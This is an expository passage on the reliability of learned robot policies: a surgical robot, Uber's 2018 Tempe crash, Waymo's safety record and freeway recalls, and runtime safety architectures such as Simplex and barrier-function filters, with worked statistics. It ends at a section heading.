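SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight organs that were not in its training data. Nobody corrected its movements, though people reloaded the clips and changed the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

The robot made mistakes and corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once and overshooting its target, and the gripper missing the gallbladder. The robot corrected each of these errors. The first network chose the right next task 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction was probably tolerable because the network could issue another one three seconds later. This allows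 the robot to recover from a missed grip, but not from cutting the wrong tube.

Eight successes in eight attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true rate were 31%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be

0.69^8 ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 31%. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for samples this small and would give 37.5%.

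Counting tasks instead of organs gives the same result. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 tasks, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2.2% per task if tasks fail independently. Over 17 tasks, that compounds to the same 31% per operation. Showing that fewer than 1% of operations fail would take about 300 organs without a failure. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate would mean more than 7,500 failed operations a year if robots did them all. A failed operation need not injure the patient if the supervising surgeon notices in time and takes over.

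The 31% limit also applies only to organs like those in the experiment. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs they obtained because the anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery branched or crossed the duct. They describe this exclusion for the training data. If they selected the eight test organs the same way, the test included no such anatomy. If they didn't, there was still a 43% chance (0.9^8) that none of the eight organs had it.

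To test the policy under changed conditions, Kim and colleagues added red dye to imitate blood, which was absent from the training images. According to the project page, the policy still performed well. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* (2025) reports that they also changed the robot's starting position. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they do not measure robustness without a count of successes and attempts for each change.

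### From a removed organ to a living patient

During the recording of the training data, a third robot arm and a rack held the organ in place, the endoscope stayed still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. People had already cleared the tissue around the two tubes so that both were visible. An operation on a living patient differs in several ways:

- Blood can flow over the tubes and hide them, whereas dye only changes their colour.
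- Breathing moves the organ while the instruments approach it.
- The anatomy may be abnormal, and the surgeon cannot exclude the patient for that reason.
- The endoscope's lens can fog up.
- The wrist cameras are too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

Losing the wrist cameras could make the robot perform much worse. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, the policy OpenVLA-OFT depended heavily on its wrist camera when the outside camera moved.

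In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. The policy then operated on four others, using two robot arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current. It completed the operation in three rabbits, controlling the robot for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, the surgeon had handed over the arm in an awkward configuration, and a joint limit stopped the robot before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

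A different learned component did fail under distribution shift. The policy required the current phase of the operation as an input, which a second network was supposed to infer from the video. Under the endoscope used for the live operations, that network's output matched the surgeon's choice of phase on only 24.6% of steps, so the surgeon selected each phase with a key. Yee and colleagues compare this with the drop in performance that such networks show between hospitals, which also affected the X-ray classifiers. In earlier trials on a rabbit cadaver, the network had jumped ahead to the final phase, cutting, within a median of 10.6 seconds, and the design did not allow it to return to an earlier phase.

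In the simulations that preceded the live operations, choosing the version of the policy with the lowest test error would have meant choosing the most dangerous one. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of the policy's image network, its error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference between one run and eleven is unlikely to be due to chance.

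Pretraining on dead tissue brought no clear benefit once the policy had at least half of the live demonstrations. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they did not test a policy in a live rabbit after training it only on dead tissue. The result is still a reason to doubt that SRT-H's success on removed organs will carry over to live tissue without new data.

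Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins roboticist behind SRT-H, told Science Friday that he expected simpler functions such as suction and holding tissue to reach operating rooms before whole procedures. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to hold the bowel for a surgeon, using 120 demonstrations on an artificial abdomen. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials under familiar conditions. It succeeded in 13 of 20 with new places to grasp, dim light, partly hidden tissue or a slightly different camera angle, a drop that could be due to chance. Without further training, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on real pig bowel outside the body.

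Mazza and colleagues trained π0.5, the general-purpose policy that did best on LIBERO-Plus, on the same demonstrations, and it failed all 20 familiar trials. It often started pulling before it had a grip. They attribute the failures to having too little data for a model of that size. Good performance on kitchen objects evidently does not transfer to bowel tissue, even after some training.

In first trials on live pigs, the policy had some successes, but the trials produced no success rate. The researchers saw the policy fail to grasp and considered the lack of depth information an evident factor. In that case, the problem lies partly in the policy's input, and more demonstrations alone might not fix it.

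*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) reports a failure that closely fits the theory of imitation learning. The training data mostly showed people bringing the instrument in from the side, but the robot more often approached from above. The paper calls the failure consistent with this mismatch, so the learned component is a likely but unproven cause.

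The next table applies the calculation used for SRT-H to the experiments with reported counts. It treats trials as independent and counts the fourth rabbit as a failure, although the policy never acted on it.

| Experiment | Tested on | Successes | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Mazza and colleagues | Artificial abdomen, familiar conditions | 17 of 20 | 34% |
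| Mazza and colleagues | Artificial abdomen, changed conditions | 13 of 20 | 56% |
| Mazza and colleagues | Pig bowel outside the body | 12 of 15 | 44% |
| Yee and colleagues | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The perfect record and the record with three failures in 20 support almost the same limit on the failure rate. None of these experiments comes close to showing the reliability a patient would expect, and the researchers present them as steps towards clinical use.

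### Injuries reported with AI-guided equipment

Hospitals already use learned components in equipment that guides surgeons. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examined the reports filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

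The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's roughly three years on the market before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

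Nobody has shown that the learned component caused these injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same event, and the FDA does not intend them to be used to determine causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Reports per year rose about ninefold, but without the number of operations before and after 2021, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from wider use or more frequent reporting.

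The type of error alleged also doesn't show whether the machine-learning software was at fault. According to Acclarent, that software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The alleged errors mostly concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. A tracking fault could mislead a surgeon even if the learned software worked correctly. Investigators would need the system's logs and the patient's scans to distinguish a tracking fault from a fault in the learned software.

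Premarket testing may not show how a learned component behaves on anatomy missing from its training data. Reuters reports that the FDA does not require patient trials for most AI-enabled devices, and that makers can instead cite similar devices that had no AI. That comparison gives little information about the learned component. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. A recall can concern any part of a device, so these figures do not show that the algorithms were at fault.

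### Delivery robots and blocked corridors

Hospital robots that carry sheets and dishes can obstruct the people who treat patients. The roboticist Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that these robots are meant to make nurses' lives easier but often make them harder. A robot that does not recognise an emergency and move aside will probably block urgent work, such as nurses pushing a critically ill patient on a gurney. He also describes robots that wait directly in front of lift doors, where people need to get in and out.

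Brooks has worked in robotics for almost five decades, and his account is good evidence that robots blocking gurneys is a real problem. He does not say how often this happens or whether it has harmed a patient. He also does not attribute the blocking to a learned component, and a robot that follows hand-written navigation rules can stop in the wrong place just as easily.

A delivery success rate would not reflect this problem. Suppose a hospital's carts block a main corridor twice a day for 30 seconds each time, and ten emergency transports pass through it every day at random times. Each transport has a 60 in 86,400 chance (about 0.07%) of arriving during a blockage, so about 2.5 transports a year would be blocked, even if the carts deliver every meal on time. The real number could be higher, because an emergency fills the corridor with people and equipment, and a cart is more likely to stop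 in a crowd.

Stopping was the right response in the fourth rabbit because a surgeon stood ready to take over. For a delivery cart, stopping can itself be a failure because the cart may block the corridor. Brooks's rule is that robots must not take away people's ability to act, particularly when the robots are failing. By that rule, a cart that any nurse can push aside is safer than one that has to wait for a technician, even if both stop equally often.

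## Driverless cars and their public safety record

Driverless cars have a longer public record than any other robots that rely on machine learning. Their software combines learned components with hand-written rules. In the United States, companies have to report the cars' crashes to the government, so outsiders can count failures as well as successes. After one early fatal crash, investigators also reconstructed what the software did in the last six seconds before impact.

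### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

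The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. The class "other" had no typical goal, so the system assumed that an object in that class would stay where it was.

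| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
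| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Her past positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the system discarded them each time it changed her classification. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

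The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment the system still predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

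A learned classifier can easily misclassify an unusual combination such as a person walking beside a bicycle. In this case, the error was far more dangerous because the system was designed not to keep the pedestrian's past positions. With those positions, it could have predicted her path even without classifying her correctly.

### The missing safeguards

When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator received no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

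The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but an independent safeguard would probably have helped a great deal.

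That left only the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had been looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. In autumn 2017, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It seldom checked videos of operators at work, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

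Uber also tested the car in conditions that the software could not handle. It allowed the car to drive on city streets in Tempe at up to 45 mph, day and night. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision, so the original sensors had probably supplied enough information to prevent it.

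### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles. This gave the fleet a lot of practice on one route but provided very little evidence about how often its cars would be in fatal crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much evidence a company would need to estimate that rate.

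Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, who carried out the study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show a rate no worse than this. With each mile as a trial, the exact form of the 3/p rule for failure-free trials gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

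A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. By the same formula, 560,000 miles without a death rule out only rates above about 535 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate. Even that overstates the evidence for the safety of Uber's software, because operators were there to prevent crashes.

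Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than putting a limit on it. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than theirs.

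The formula assumes that every mile is driven by the same system in the same conditions, but a software update changes the system. Miles driven before the update are still some evidence if most of the driving behaviour stays the same, but the formula doesn't include a way to decide how much to count them. Restarting the count at each update would make the formula nearly useless for estimating death rates. If a company's fleet drove 17 million miles a month and used a software version for one month without a death, this would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate.

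Driving conditions change from city to city, and so does the human crash rate that driverless cars have to beat. In Waymo's published comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with three injury crashes per million miles would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix.

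### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American robotaxi service. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
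|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. This difference is too large to be due to chance, so the validity of the result depends on whether the comparison is fair.

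For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It includes injuries to anyone involved, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven from the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo calculates both rates from the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

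Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. They drive more in dense districts, where people also crash more, so Waymo weights the human rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. This is the reweighting used for covariate shift, applied to parts of a city instead of training images. Waymo cannot correct for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

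The other adjustment allows for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of the total. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but without it the human rate would fall only to about 2.6, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but this figure covers a different kind of crash and includes data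 up to June 2026, so both results can be right. The exception is still a reason to check each city separately.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. A comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, sets a somewhat higher standard by using only human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the difference, but the claims do not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

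### What the record leaves out

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not settle the question of deaths, because the calculation requires a record without a single death. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It gives no separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

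The national rate would produce about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were 80% lower, the chance of at least one death over that distance would still be 45%. A single death would therefore be weak evidence against the cars, particularly since crashes count regardless of who caused them. In August 2026, for example, a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's analysis ended in June and does not cover Dallas, but a similar death could count in a later analysis.

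Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow, so the 82% figure does not measure how safely the cars drive in heavy snow.

Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data.

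### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that the unusual situations on freeways differ from those on city streets, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineer, mentioned construction work and police activity, and noted that collisions at higher speeds are more severe.

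Both situations caused trouble within a year. In May 2026, a Bay Area passenger posted a video with a written account saying that his Waymo had driven through cones and accelerated past construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo then paused its freeway rides. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) adds that a second video from the passenger showed a remote operator taking over before this began, so the software may not have been solely responsible. But in June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after several had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* and later coverage. A robotaxi recall usually means a software change.

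Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

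Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November that cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

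The DMV stressed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the November failures came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. Waymo has had the same difficulty with school buses. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating whether the new software worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A fix that works in the scenes engineers have collected may fail in a new one where the cones or the bus are positioned differently.

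### Why a good average can hide these failures

The freeway failures did not affect the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only city streets and counts crashes that injure someone, and the cars in the construction zones hit nobody. Including freeways would hardly change the average, because the dangerous situations are rare.

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs past a closed lane, and that the risk of injury there is 100 times as high as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only 0.1%, from 0.670 to 0.671 injury crashes per million miles, even though a road worker in the closure would face the full hundredfold risk.

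Waymo says that its cars pass safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. This shows that the cars can usually handle them, but at that volume, a fleet that got 99.999% of them right would still get one wrong about every ten days. The total also includes many more simple scenes, such as a few cones beside a city street, than closed freeways, so it gives little information about how well the cars handle a closed freeway.

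Shared software adds to the problem because every car that runs it can make the same mistake. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101, probably because they ran the same software and saw much the same scene. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly. But a correction that works improves every car in the fleet, while each new human driver has to learn the lesson again.

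The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The crash rate is the better measure of how well a car drives, but the number of accidents also matters to a city that has to deal with the blocked roads and emergency calls.

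### What a limited operational domain achieves

California's ban shrinks the operational domain of Waymo's cars. It immediately removes the risk of their entering a closed freeway, before anyone has found a remedy, and lets them continue on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that some passengers will have longer trips. The cars will also drive more miles on city streets, which carry a risk of their own.

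Companies can use a map to limit where a car drives itself. Uber's system, for example, would not switch on outside the routes the company had mapped. Limits on driving conditions are harder to enforce, because someone or something has to notice when the conditions change. Uber relied on its operators to obey the limits on rain and snow, but a driverless car has no operator on board. Waymo's staff can withdraw the fleet when they see bad weather coming, as they did in four southern cities in May 2026 after cars had driven into flooded areas.

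Construction closures are more difficult because they can appear overnight on roads that the map shows as open. A rule against entering closed lanes does not help if the car fails to recognise the closure. Banning the car from all freeways is much cruder, but it does not depend on the car's ability to recognise cones. The ban leaves some of the problem in place, because city streets also have roadworks and police directing traffic.

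The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. The number of closures its cars encounter matters more as evidence of this than the number of miles they drive. To show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one freeway closure in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, at closures that vary enough in layout, lighting and signs. Waymo has continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can prevent accidents while it collects this evidence. Simulation could supply many more encounters, but it would have to represent the closures that the cars misread.

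### Whether average risk is the right test

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that being safer than the average human driver is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen propose that safety should include constraints that a vehicle must meet, as well as a low total risk. A lower total could hide a higher risk for one group, such as pedestrians. A low total also doesn't excuse careless driving, just as a person who has driven for 20 years without an accident is still held responsible for driving past a stopped school bus.

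Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists is reassuring. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers, and in 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with about 65. But Waymo publishes no such comparison for road workers or children getting off a bus, the people the recalled software put at risk. Koopman's argument applies well to both groups.

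The usual reply is that human drivers fail too, and that they killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. Waymo also cites a RAND study whose model found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. If Waymo's comparison is even roughly right, banning its cars from city streets would cause injuries, because most of its passengers would travel in cars with human drivers instead.

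This is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road, but a much weaker defence of any particular failure, because a regulator can restrict freeway driving and keep the benefit on city streets. The argument also needs evidence that the cars do better than people in the situation where the failure occurred, and Waymo does not yet have enough freeway miles for that comparison. Waymo itself relies on a safety case, not the average, when deciding whether to release software, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the safety case was sound.

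The two standards can lead to different judgements of the same event, such as a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who stood up and walked away. Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026) reports Waymo's model-based estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) asks whether a careful person who saw a school, a crossing guard and a blocked view would already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed the caution expected near a school, and Waymo's comparison of braking does not measure that caution.

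## Monitors and safety filters around a learned policy

A simple component can prevent harm even if it cannot do the job itself. In simulations, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off usually prevented the fatal collision in Tempe, though it could not have driven the car. Roboticists apply this idea to learned policies that nobody can verify. They let the policy do the task and surround it with simpler components that limit its commands, watch for failures or take over.

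### Simplex

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) described a general design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explained the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow but proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items on a list but not add, delete or alter any. A check then goes through the result once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct.

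A robot can rarely check a movement this way, because there may be no test for whether a movement is correct. Sha's solution was to let the robot carry out a command of unknown quality as long as a simple, verified controller could still recover from the resulting state. A Simplex system has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

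The decision module has to switch to the backup controller while there is still room to stop. Suppose a hospital cart has a top speed of 1 m/s, brakes at 0.5 m/s², and checks its path ten times a second. It needs 1 metre to stop and can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch while at least 1.1 metres of corridor are clear. If it waits until only half a metre is left, the cart will hit the obstacle even if the backup controller works perfectly.

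Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs best over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which engineers had understood for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the second controller can handle.

Simplex offers a proof that depends on three assumptions listed by Sha: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the kinds of fault the designers considered. The proof also needs accurate information about the state of the machine. The design suits learned policies because the proof assumes nothing about the quality of the complex controller. A policy can behave in any way in an unfamiliar kitchen without invalidating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled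 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller verifiable.

In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control for good once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain the network while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. Its system checks the backup's proposed commands during operation and keeps a sequence that has already passed the check. The paper proves the design safe and applies it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

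### A safety filter for a robot approaching a person

Unlike Simplex, a safety filter leaves the policy in control and changes a command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit of safety.

For a robot approaching a person, let d be the distance between them and m the minimum distance the robot must keep. The barrier function is the remaining gap, h = d − m. The filter lets the gap shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its size:

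Rate of change of h ≥ −g · h

The gain g sets how cautious the filter is, with a lower value making the robot slow down earlier. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, the gap shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ g(d − m)

With d = 0.8 m, m = 0.3 m and g = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The filter reduces a policy command of 0.7 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m and to zero at 0.3 m.

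The shrinking limit provably keeps the robot from coming too close. A robot that always moves as fast as the filter permits has a gap of 0.5 · e^(−t) metres after t seconds. The gap is 18 cm after one second and 2.5 cm after three, and it never reaches zero. A slower robot stays further away. For an arm with many joints, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the policy's. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which describes a filter for VLAs, calls the approach computationally fast and minimally invasive.

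The robot also has to carry out the filter's commands promptly. In this example, its brakes must be able to slow it by 0.5 m/s every second. The distance d must be measured from the nearest part of the robot, including anything it is holding. The limit also assumes that the person is standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit falls to g(d − m) − w. At 0.8 m from a person walking at 1 m/s, the limit is −0.5 m/s, so the robot would have to back away. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition. Uber's software in Tempe mispredicted the woman's path, and a filter using its predictions would have had the wrong value for w.

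### When the camera is wrong

Now suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 0.3 m. When the person is 0.8 m away, the filter receives a distance of 1.1 m and permits 0.8 m/s. At the 0.3 m minimum, it receives 0.6 m and still permits 0.3 m/s. The limit reaches zero only when the true distance is zero. At the maximum permitted speed, the robot passes the minimum after about one second and is 4 cm from the person after three.

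The mathematics is still correct, but it proves only that the *measured* distance stays above 0.3 m. This holds for the actual distance to the person only if perception is accurate, and perception is often a learned component that can fail under distribution shift like any other.

If engineers know that the camera never overestimates by more than E, they can subtract E from every measurement:

v ≤ g(measured distance − E − m)

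With E = 0.3 m, a reading of 1.1 m gives a limit of 0.5 m/s, which is right for a true distance of 0.8 m. The robot is slower than necessary whenever the camera is accurate, since a correct reading of 0.8 m now permits only 0.2 m/s. Control theorists have developed this idea into measurement-robust barrier functions, which *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites among earlier work. But E comes from measurements, so an error limit established in daylight may not hold at night, and no value of E helps if the camera misses the person altogether.

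Another precaution is to have the perception system report its confidence. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied this to a laboratory testbed where cars had been colliding because a vision system misjudged their locations. After Crenshaw's changes, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and a car stopped if its location was uncertain. This protects against errors made with low confidence, but not against confident mistakes, which are common under distribution shift.

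### What filters achieve in tests

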